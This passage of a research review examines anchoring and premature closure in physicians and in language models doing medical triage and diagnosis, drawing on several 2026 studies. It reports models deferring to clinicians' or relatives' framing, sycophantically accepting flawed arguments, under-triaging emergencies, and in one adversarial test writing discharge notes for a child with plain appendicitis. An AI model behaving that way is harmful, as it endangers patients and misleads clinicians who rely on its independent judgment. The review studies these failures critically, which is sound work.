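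The relatives' remarks affected the recommendations in borderline cases, where physicians considered either of two neighboring levels acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with a remark, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate that, within any one scenario, a remark multiplied the odds of a shift by 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give an odds ratio of only about 4.5 because they don't account for some scenarios shifting more easily than others.

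The change was less serious than an odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. Of the 32 shifted responses with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. Reassurance from relatives clearly made the advice less stable, but the evidence that it made the advice less urgent is weak, because only 21 of all 40 shifts, with or without a remark, were toward less urgent care.

In cases with a single correct level, the remarks had no significant effect. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.9% of the urgent and emergency cases without a remark and 13.4% with one, so the difference was in the opposite direction. This pattern would also make sense for a careful reader, since a relative's opinion should count most when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

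### How much the answer format matters

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object more specifically that the study's prompts imposed rules that real users don't: the model had to reply with a single letter, use only the information in the message and answer even if it would normally ask a question.

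Their first experiment supported the objection. They wrote their own asthma emergency case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. When GPT-5.2 had to choose a letter, it picked the emergency department 4 times, but in free text it recommended emergency care all 25 times. With the same change to free text, Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 6 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were correct every time in both formats.

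The second experiment used the original cases and gave the opposite result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 basic vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and allowed free-text answers, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a multiple-choice letter, it was 21%. So forced-choice answers produced under-triage on the asthma case the researchers wrote, but they can't explain the failures on the original cases.

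Part of the 50% comes from scoring. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the scorers recorded as "within 24–48 hours" because the four-level scale has no same-day option. 60% of the free-text answers also told the patient to seek emergency care if some further finding was present, such as a reading they could check at home. A triage agent that can hold a conversation could ask about that finding before deciding. But a patient who is struggling to breathe and never checks it would still have been told to wait.

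The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often language models miss emergencies. It also includes the variations in race, barriers and relatives' remarks, and ChatGPT Health made only one error on the four basic vignettes. Later systems have done better on other cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses about respiratory problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Those are overall error rates, so they don't show whether a relative's remark would still shift the advice.

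### Does the reply affect the anchoring result?

An early label mostly does not steer language models. The replication on 60 vignettes left out the versions with relatives' remarks, so it did not test the effect of those remarks.

But in a smaller check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original prompt to run all 16 versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, without test results, through two models. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 13 of 16 versions without a remark and 3 of 16 with one. For the ketoacidosis case alone, the counts were 8 of 8 without a remark and 1 of 8 with one.

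In clear emergencies, the remarks had a large effect on Claude Opus 4.6, whereas ChatGPT Health had shown no effect. The check of Claude covered only two scenarios, ran each version once, and used the forced-choice format. Nobody has shown that the effect persists when the model can answer freely or ask a question.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to another system, OpenEvidence, which serves physicians and retrieves medical literature before it answers. The relatives' remarks did not change its recommendations (odds ratio 1.08, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.88). It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, but none when the prompt included test results and vital signs.

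However, OpenEvidence erred toward caution in less urgent cases. It over-triaged 68.0% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 64.8%. It also declined to give a triage level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for less urgent problems described by symptoms alone. The two services differ in their models, sources and intended users, so the comparison can't show which difference protected OpenEvidence from the influence of the remarks.

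### Referral notes and labels about the person

A referral letter is closer to a hospital handoff than a relative's remark is, because the label comes from another clinician. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases of patients referred to a joint and autoimmune disease clinic and had each one rephrased three times. They ran the cases through five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in more than 200,000 queries, changing the wording of the referral or the description of the patient while keeping the clinical facts the same.

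When the referring clinician's note was dismissive, the models consistently agreed less with the experts, mainly because they rated cases as less urgent. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to a ward doctor reading "CHF flare-up, waiting for a bed", because a colleague's opinion influenced the models' answers along with the facts.

Describing the patient as anxious raised the share of the models' answers that attributed the symptoms to psychological causes from 4.5% at baseline to 13.1%. This could delay diagnosis for a patient with an autoimmune disease even if the urgency level stayed the same, because the next clinician would start from a psychological explanation.

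Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested whether labels change language models' triage choices, using real emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, UT Southwestern, 2026). They paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source models which patient should go first. With neutral clinical information, all three models chose the sicker patient well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the record and checked whether the choice changed.

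*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who would deteriorate as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest rates for any combination of model and hospital, and the results varied a lot between models. The frequent-visitor label did some harm in every combination tested.

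The experiment also compared stigmatizing descriptions with neutral ones. Alexander reports that harmful shifts were more common with the stigmatizing wording in all of the pairs, with gaps ranging from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some pairs differ in their facts as well as their tone. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day has different medical risks from someone on stable treatment, so a model should not treat the two alike. But those risks mostly justify more urgency, which makes a drop in priority harder to defend.

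A good model should give the frequent-visitor label some weight if people who come to the emergency department often are less likely to deteriorate than other patients with the same vital signs. The researchers added the label themselves, so the patients' outcomes can't show whether this is true. A hospital could use its own records to compare deterioration rates in frequent and infrequent visitors who looked equally ill on arrival.

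### Race and insurance

Several of these experiments found no clear effect of demographic labels. Omar and colleagues had expected such labels to distort triage most, but found no detectable effect of race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status or a language barrier. Alexander reports that adding race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harmful shifts in Jarrett and colleagues' comparisons. This null result also serves as a control, because if any extra sentence could mislead the models, these details should have been as harmful as the frequent-visitor label.

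Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex or access barriers such as insurance, but their experiment could have missed an important effect. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of urgent and emergency cases when the patient was Black and 14.3% when the patient was white. The data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 8 points in one direction to 14 in the other.

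Other studies do report demographic bias. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined emergency triage by sex and race together and, as its title indicates, found widespread bias. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect descriptors of patients, each in a positive and a negative version, and found discriminatory behavior. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which teams of open-weight models triaged the same chest pain case with and without the word "Black". In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the case more urgent when the word was included, and in the other three the word made no difference.

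The last result is compatible with Jarrett and colleagues' null finding because the two experiments measured different things. Jarrett and colleagues counted only harmful shifts, in which a label lowers the priority of a patient who is about to deteriorate. Wang and colleagues counted changes in either direction. Raising one patient's priority can still harm others who then wait longer.

### Why labels steer models

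Researchers have several explanations, and none of these experiments was designed to choose between them.

The most common explanation for this anchoring is that developers train models to agree with people. After a model's initial training, developers adjust it partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and people often prefer answers that support their own view. Lopez and colleagues attribute much of the anchoring they observed to this stage, which companies design for consumers and not for clinical work. GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, which fits this explanation. But the researchers compared finished models and did not vary the training, so their results can't show that it caused the anchoring.

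A tendency to agree with the user also doesn't easily explain the effects of labels like "frequent visitor", because the user had not expressed an opinion about that patient.

Models may instead treat whatever a clinician writes as established fact. Lopez and colleagues suggest this may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way more often to bare assertions than to arguments, though they say their experiments do not identify the mechanism. When they had the clinician express uncertainty, the models they tested recovered most of the accuracy lost to flawed reasoning. That result fits this explanation, but it also fits a tendency to agree with the user, because endorsing a view the clinician doubts would hardly count as agreeing with them. A researcher could separate the two explanations by attributing the same wrong diagnosis to the user in one test and to an old note in another. If the models are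 mainly agreeing with the user, the diagnosis should have a stronger effect when it is attributed to the user.

Some of the movement may be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model assigns a 50% probability to an embolism and then reads a clinician's list that leaves it out. If clinicians omit the true diagnosis from such lists 20% of the time and any particular wrong one 80% of the time, the omission is a quarter as likely when the patient has an embolism as when the patient doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an embolism falls to 20%. A model that relies on competent clinicians should therefore lose some accuracy when researchers secretly give it a defective list.

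This defense is limited because the instructions asked for an independent analysis, and a physician who requests one does not want their own opinion repeated back. It also doesn't apply to GPT-4o's 78.5%, because an argument for a diagnosis that doesn't fit the case should make a reader trust the clinician less.

When a label describes the person, its effect on a model most likely comes from the text the model learned from. Staff often take patients known as "frequent flyers" less seriously, and Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the stigma in clinical language carries over into the models' judgments, according to Alexander. Humans and models make similar errors, which supports this explanation, but testing it directly would require changing the training text and checking whether the effect disappeared.

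Models may also notice later evidence without giving it enough weight. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on written conversations between triage nurses and patients. The models assigned an ESI level after the opening exchange, which contains the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again at four later points. Their agreement with the correct level did not improve significantly as the conversation went on.

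When asked, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified warning signs from the rest of the conversation, and found more of them in the sicker patients, so they had not overlooked the later information. Srirag and colleagues measured how much probability the four open-weight models gave to the correct level. By the end of the conversation, that probability had typically fallen to between about a half and a sixth of what it had been after the opening exchange. Three clinicians who read 50 of the same conversations agreed closely with the correct levels, so the conversations contained the information needed to choose them.

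The researchers also deleted parts of the conversations. Removing the chief complaint changed the models' agreement with the correct level, while removing later exchanges made almost no difference. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. But when they moved the chief complaint to the end of the conversation, the models' final answers agreed with the correct levels as well as before. Moving it should have made a difference if its influence came from being first. The models may instead give too much weight to that kind of statement wherever it appears, in which case putting the label lower in the note would not protect the woman in bed 12.

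## Stopping the search too early

The invented patient's physician started a diuretic without listing what else could explain her breathlessness. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon found that this kind of premature closure was the most common single cause of diagnostic error. They studied 100 errors involving internists, identified through autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths.

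The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where possible and sorted the causes. Cognitive causes, such as misjudging the importance of a finding, contributed to 74 of the errors. System causes, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65. Seven errors were nobody's fault, so 46 of the other 93 must have had causes of both kinds. The error with the woman in bed 12 also had both, because the physician stopped looking early and the nurse had been too busy to record her week in bed.

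Graber and colleagues could study only errors that someone had noticed. A newer Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reduces that problem because two clinicians reviewed hospital admissions from 2022 in random order. They found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients. In 40 of the 52, doctors had not considered the correct diagnosis, and in 30 they had not acted on a critical finding from the physical examination.

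### The hindsight problem

Reviewers who know a diagnosis was wrong may see bias in reasoning they would have accepted if the diagnosis had been right. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* They gave eight ambiguous cases to 37 physicians, all members of a society for improving diagnosis, and asked them to pick out the biases in each case from a list. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

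The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also barely agreed on which biases were present, scoring between 0.000 and 0.044 for the individual biases on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The reviewers in the 2005 study knew that every diagnosis they looked at had been wrong, so they probably counted too many premature closures. They also had no correctly diagnosed patients for comparison. Doctors often stop early and turn out to be right, and without knowing how often that happens, nobody can tell how much stopping early adds to the risk of error.

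One way to avoid hindsight bias is to judge a decision by the risk at the time. In the earlier invented example, the patient's risk of an embolism is 11% once the physician knows about her week in bed and sore calf. That is well above the 2% threshold for testing, so stopping without a test would be premature even if she turned out to have no clot, as eight in nine such patients would. If her risk had been 1%, stopping would have been reasonable even if she did have a clot.

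### Gaps in knowledge

Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016) raise a different objection in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*. They accept that experiments can induce biases, but argue that nobody has established how much these biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. They also report that teaching doctors to recognize biases does not reduce errors, but helping them reorganize their knowledge has small, consistent benefits. If they are right, a doctor who stops at heart failure may simply not know enough about how a clot in the lung can present.

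Graber and colleagues found that inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause, and *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) also disputes that it is the main one. But the same article notes that doctors rarely document their reasoning and may not be aware of its steps. A doctor who doesn't know the signs of an embolism and one who knows them but stops too soon could write identical notes. Both explanations can also apply to the same error. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* lists premature closure among the most common errors and notes that poor diagnostic skills, such as difficulty reading scans, may cause it.

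Language models know a great deal of medicine, so if they settle on an answer too soon, a lack of textbook knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Exam questions with no correct answer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure in a model as committing to an answer when it would be safer to ask for more information, decline or send the patient for urgent care. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the researchers tested five models for this behavior on exam questions and written conversations.

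The exam questions came from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. The researchers removed the correct option from half of the questions and told the models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. If such a question asked what caused the invented patient's breathlessness and offered only heart failure, pneumonia, asthma and anemia, a model that picked heart failure would fail it.

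The table shows how often each model committed when it should not have. The last two columns cover the written conversations. A prompt urging caution lowered every figure, but most stayed high.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | HealthBench conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 68% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 82% | 25% | 59% |
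| Grok 3 | 75% | 73% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 53% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 74% | 45% | 91% |

A model may fail the exam test because it settles on an answer too soon, or because it has learned that exam questions almost always have a correct option and that guessing usually scores better than leaving a blank. One line of instructions allowing the models to abstain may not override a habit learned from many ordinary exam questions. Some questions may also have had a defensible answer left, because when a question asks for the best next step, the second-best step can still be reasonable.

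The rankings suggest that exam habit plays a large part. The five models rank in the same order on both exams, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with the fewest errors to Claude Opus 4.7 with the most. The order is very different on the conversations, where Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the adversarial requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro was second worst on HealthBench. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.2 between MedQA and HealthBench and −0.1 between MedQA and the adversarial requests.

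Different models did worst in the two formats, which suggests that a single tendency to answer too soon does not explain all the results. Handler and colleagues conclude that there is such a tendency, because every model failed often in both formats. Both conclusions could be partly right, since all the models may answer too readily while the format determines which does so most. Five models are too few to settle the question. Either way, a hospital could not use the exam scores to choose the model least likely to stop early with a patient.

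### Missing details in patients' questions

The HealthBench test is closer to what a triage agent does. It used 861 text conversations about health, scored against criteria written by physicians. In 181 of them, the message left out important details but contained no obvious danger signs, and the models answered without asking for those details 73% to 96% of the time. In another 180, the message also lacked details but the problem could be urgent, and the failure rate was lower, at 5% to 36%.

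Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing information. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because they defined failure differently in the two groups. A model failed in the low-risk group if it answered without asking for clarification, and in the urgent group if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate urgent care. A model that replied "go to the emergency department now" without asking anything would pass in the urgent group, so the lower failure rate there doesn't show that models ask more questions when the stakes are higher.

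The low-risk rate may also overstate the problem. The baseline prompt told each model to give a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions. And some of the failures don't look like premature closure in a doctor. When a patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. It should have asked about medication and family history, but it did not settle on a single cause.

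These low-risk conversations were about a fifth of the HealthBench set but accounted for 17 of the 30 percentage points in the average failure rate. The ratings came from GPT-5.4, which also had the lowest failure rate. Ratings from a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed fairly well with GPT-5.4's.

Even so, the difference between the groups matters for a patient like the woman in bed 12, because the nurse's note omits the details that make her case urgent. A message that an 82-year-old with heart failure is short of breath again might look like a familiar flare-up. If a model responds mainly to stated danger signs, that message would be unlikely to trigger a question about her legs.

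Physicians wrote the 191 adversarial requests to push models into unsafe answers. In one, a physician described a 5-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics and a follow-up in the morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, and in some responses the model named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis while still documenting the discharge. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The models that complied followed someone else's plan when it contradicted the facts, which is a danger in any handoff. They had not stopped the search too early, because the diagnosis was plain from the request.

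### When the model has to ask for the findings

None of these tests lets a model look anything up, but a triage agent can. A better test of whether an agent stops searching too soon would give it findings only when it asks for them.

In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When the models received the complete case, their first-choice diagnosis was correct 47% to 69% of the time. When they had to question the patient and order the tests themselves, this fell to 16% to 35%.

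That gap shows that the models often had the knowledge to recognize the disease but failed to collect the findings they needed. The true gap may be smaller, because the models could have seen the published case reports in training, and this would have helped them most when they had the full text. Norman's objection also still applies in part, since choosing which test to order takes medical knowledge too. An AI classifier attributed 291 of 738 failures to premature closure and 348 to a poor choice of hypotheses.

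*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes OncoRounds, a similar test with far fewer cases but many more models. The study used 20 fictional patients with blood cancers and related disorders to test 32 models released between December 2024 and February 2026. A hematologist wrote the cases for the study, so they could not have been in the models' training data.

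Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, the first week on the ward and a final work-up. The model starts each round with a short description of the situation and can request one item at a time, such as a blood count or a biopsy result. It decides when to stop and commit to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Genetic results and the detailed treatment history become available only in the final round. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini grade each answer against a reference for that round.

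| | Outpatient visit | First week on the ward | Final work-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Diagnosis fully right | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly right | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Every model did worst on the list of alternative diagnoses, where the average was 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. That would fit premature closure, although the researchers caution that the list is also the most subjective part to grade.

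The sharpest change came in the final round, when models obtained only about a quarter of the available data. Several requested one or two items and then committed to an answer without looking at the genetic results that determine treatment. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the long record of earlier requests and answers hurt the models' performance, and that training on complete cases did not teach them to seek out data.

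The rules of the test may also have contributed to early stopping. A case ended if the model made too many invalid requests. Across all rounds, 17% of requests were invalid and another 15% were for items not yet available. After several rejected requests, a model had some reason to stop asking. A hospital record system wouldn't lock out a doctor for requesting the wrong test, but an agent might also stop searching after repeated errors from a search tool.

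Models that obtained more of the data scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. Differences in data gathering could therefore account for about half of the variation in scores between models. But a stronger model may be better at both asking and diagnosing, so the correlation doesn't prove that requesting more data would raise a given model's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B made almost the same number of requests per round, 4.3 and 4.1, but scored 64.8% and 40.2%.

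Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by how they gather information, not by their medical knowledge, but they did not test this by running the same cases with all the data supplied. Some of the lost marks look like gaps in knowledge. For example, Grok 4 and Arcee Trinity identified one patient's leukemia but named it using an outdated classification. The researchers also compare the models' failures to those of novice doctors, but no doctors took the test.

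### Whether wrong first diagnoses persisted

Braitsch and colleagues also compared the first and last diagnoses in 630 runs, each with one model and one case. They counted a partly right diagnosis as wrong.

| First diagnosis | Runs | Fully right in the final round | Not fully right in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 307 | 151 (49%) | 156 (51%) |
| Wrong or partly right | 323 | 111 (34%) | 212 (66%) |

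By the researchers' own counts, 66% of wrong diagnoses persisted, compared with 49% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.3. The researchers call this "nearly twice the rate", which would fit a comparison between the 66% of wrong diagnoses that stayed wrong and the 34% that recovered.

A model that started with the right diagnosis was therefore 15 percentage points more likely to finish with it. Anchoring could produce that difference, but so could the difficulty of the cases. If a case is easy for a model, it will probably do well in both the first round and the last. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same model a right or wrong first diagnosis at random and compare its final diagnoses.

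Much of the apparent decline from right to wrong reflects stricter grading. In one case, the reference diagnosis in the first round was just "myelodysplastic syndrome", a disorder in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells. By the final round, the patient had developed acute myeloid leukemia, and the reference also specified its subtype, chromosome changes and risk category, and that it had relapsed or resisted treatment. Of the 29 models that got the first diagnosis right, 26 fell short of full marks in the final round. They had typically dropped the early diagnosis and correctly named the leukemia, but left out part of the description.

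That case and two others account for 70 of the 156 right diagnoses the models lost. Without those three, 63% of right first diagnoses stayed right. In another case, where the reference barely changed between rounds, all 30 models that started right finished right. Across all cases, the number of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 107 to 73.

Stricter grading is fair, because treatment for these cancers depends on the details. Some of the omissions would also be dangerous in a handoff. One patient had leukemia, a pulmonary embolism and right-sided heart failure. Gemini 3 Flash's final diagnosis correctly named the relapsed leukemia and its mutation but left out the embolism and the heart failure, so the next doctor to read it wouldn't learn about either. The graders apparently gave full marks to the same model's first-round answer, which didn't mention the embolism either.

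The models varied widely in how often they corrected diagnoses they had not got fully right at first. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six, Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, Qwen3 Next 80B one of 14, and Gemini 3.1 Pro none of nine. These numbers are too small to rank the models precisely, but the differences are large enough that persistence is probably not a fixed property of language models. Newer models also tended to score higher overall.

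### Calling a model's reasoning "anchored"

Seventeen of the 32 models produced a full written record of their reasoning. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read 1,008 of these records, score their quality and label any errors. It found errors in only 89 (8.8%). The most common labels were premature closure, anchoring and search satisficing, which means stopping after finding one plausible explanation.

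These labels are open to the same hindsight objection as the reviews of doctors' errors. The researchers say that the evaluator judged each error by what the model knew at the time, but the evaluator's comments often refer to the correct answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a 70-year-old man with a new lump on his ankle. He was taking two drugs that prevent infections, and the model inferred that he had HIV and a skin cancer associated with it. The evaluator called this anchoring and noted that the patient was "actually HIV-negative". But the model had included the right kind of disease, lymphoma, in its first list of possible diagnoses and ranked it too low.

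Other labels are harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a confirmation bias label in one case even though its written reasoning explicitly rejected its first diagnosis and reached the correct one. DeepSeek V3.2 received the same label, with no explanation of the error, for a correct diagnosis.

The models' grades may also have influenced their answers. In a case of a rare blood cancer, Qwen3 Next 80B kept a wrong diagnosis of a lymphoma-like transplant complication, which the evaluator called anchoring. The model's reasoning cites its grade from the previous round, which marked the diagnosis as partly correct, as a reason to keep it. A doctor might well have done the same if a supervisor had called the diagnosis partly right.

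Zwaan and colleagues' experiment suggests a fix for human reviewers that would be easy to apply here. Researchers could hide the correct answer from the evaluator, or show it the same reasoning with different outcomes and check whether its labels change. Until someone does this, the share of available data that a model requested is better evidence of premature closure than the evaluator's labels, because it can be measured without knowing how the case ended.

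Well-written reasoning is also weak evidence that a model looked far enough. The evaluator gave 91% of the records at least 6 points out of 10, the usual threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. A clinician checking an agent's work would need to see which results the agent never opened, as well as how it reasoned from the ones it did open.

### Whether more questions would help

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether stopping too soon was the whole problem by making newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, continue. The models questioned simulated patients who had one to four conditions at once and had to identify all of the conditions from a list of candidates. No model named the exact set in more than 10% of these conversations.

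The researchers then made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions after it would normally have stopped, up to a total of 20. For patients with three conditions, it had found an average of only 1.4 of them by the end. The extra questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses.

GPT-5.6 also gained less information from each question than a simple decision tree did, even though it asked more questions. Kesmen and colleagues compared the two on a set of respiratory cases, using a tree that always picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. Even when given the tree's findings or the full record, GPT-5.6 still often missed the second condition, although a simple statistical classifier could identify most pairs of conditions from the same record.

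These failures matter for the woman in bed 12 because she has a clot as well as heart failure. When patients had two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6 found the one suggested by the opening findings about twice as often as it found the other. It found the second condition 51% of the time when the opening included symptoms that both conditions can cause, compared with 37% when the opening symptoms belonged only to the first.

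GPT-5.6 named both conditions in only 32% of cases with shared symptoms, compared with 27% of cases without them, even though its instructions told it not to stop at one diagnosis. Breathlessness is a shared symptom, so "short of breath" might give a model a better chance of finding the clot than "swollen ankles" would.

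## Keeping a wrong diagnosis as new results arrive

Asking more questions helps only if the answers can change the diagnosis. Suppose the woman in bed 12 is still breathless on her second day on the ward, after several doses of diuretic. That is a reason to doubt that excess fluid is the cause, but a doctor who is sure of heart failure may conclude that it is just hard to treat and that she needs a bigger dose. This error differs from stopping the search too early, because the doctor has the evidence but misinterprets it.

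Diagnostic momentum can then build if the next note reads "heart failure, slow to respond to diuretics", which sounds more settled than the earlier "CHF flare-up".

### How physicians read neutral findings

When people evaluate new information in a way that supports the belief they are already forming, psychologists call it information distortion. *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues, 2012) measured it by giving 102 family physicians three written cases, each with two competing diagnoses. In one case, the patient was short of breath from either chronic lung disease or heart failure.

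Each case opened with findings that favored one of the two diagnoses (the "steer"). The physicians then saw neutral findings and rated how strongly each one favored either diagnosis. Another 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, separately from the cases, so they had no leading diagnosis to bias their ratings.

Compared with this control group, the physicians who had read the steer rated neutral findings as supporting the diagnosis they already considered more likely. The more strongly they believed in that diagnosis, the more they distorted the next finding. Physicians with over ten years in practice distorted findings by an average of 1.04 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.78 for their juniors.

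The third case ended with findings that contradicted the diagnosis suggested by the steer. Of the physicians who had initially leaned toward that diagnosis, 56% still favored it at the end. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that those who had distorted the evidence more were more likely to still favor it.

The 56% is only slightly higher than we would expect if the order of the findings made no difference. The findings that contradicted the initial diagnosis for physicians steered toward heart failure were the opening findings for those steered toward lung disease, so by the end everyone had read the same findings in different orders. If order made no difference, both groups would reach the same verdicts, and about half of all physicians would favor the diagnosis they had been steered toward.

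In *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014) repeated the experiment with two new groups. At the end, only 33% of one group and 35% of the other favored the diagnosis they had been steered toward, while 54% of each favored the competing diagnosis. The physicians seem to have given more weight to the later findings than to their first impression.

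These physicians still distorted the evidence. They underrated its support for the competing diagnosis by nearly one point on an 11-point scale, though they rated its support for the leading diagnosis about as the control group did. A doctor who did this with the woman in bed 12 would give her sore calf too little weight as a sign of a clot, but would not treat it as a sign of heart failure.

The 2014 experiment differed from the earlier one only in asking physicians to rate each diagnosis separately, which may have made them think harder about the competing diagnosis. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) examined whether such rating scales change the judgments they are meant to measure.

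Letting physicians choose which findings to see is a better way to test whether distortion causes errors. In *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016) gave 148 family physicians a case that could be either a common, harmless condition or a rare, serious one. The findings never ruled out the serious disease, so the right decision was to refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians chose a diagnosis after a short description, then clicked labeled buttons to reveal findings until they felt ready to decide.

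The physicians' first diagnosis strongly predicted their final one (odds ratio 4.78), and distortion statistically accounted for the whole link. Among physicians who settled on the harmless diagnosis, 70% did not refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who settled on the serious one. Both groups looked at about the same number of findings, so stopping early doesn't explain the difference. However, the physicians picked their own first diagnosis, so their experience with similar patients could have shaped both that choice and how they read the findings.

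Physicians' confidence in a diagnosis does not show whether they are discounting evidence against it. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (2009), physicians who diagnosed a pulled muscle played down important findings that others took as evidence of a heart problem. Most of the physicians were fairly or very certain of their diagnosis.

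### From one reader to a chain

These experiments follow one physician through one case, not a chain of people. There is little direct evidence on diagnostic momentum, and comparing admission diagnoses with discharge diagnoses would reveal only the errors that someone corrected. Robles, Abel and colleagues (2026) did a qualitative study of how interim diagnoses relate to missed chances to find cancer in primary care. Its title begins with a quotation, *One of the hardest things in medicine is challenging an initial diagnosis*.

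Small distortions could add up over a chain of doctors even if none of them makes a large mistake. In the earlier example, the woman's odds of an embolism were 1 to 40, or 2.4%, before anyone considered her calf. Suppose four neutral results now arrive, each seen by a different doctor. They should leave the odds unchanged, but each doctor reads the result as mild support for heart failure and divides the odds of an embolism by 1.5. After one result the odds are 1 to 60, or 1.6%, already below the 2% at which the physician would test. After four they are about 1 to 200, or 0.5%.

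Unlike double counting, this error would survive a perfect record of where each label came from. The doctors are misreading new and independent results.

### When a language model stays wrong

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) reports that of 630 steps a language model began with a wrong diagnosis, 572 (91%) also ended with a wrong one. This looks like strong evidence of the same failure in a language model.

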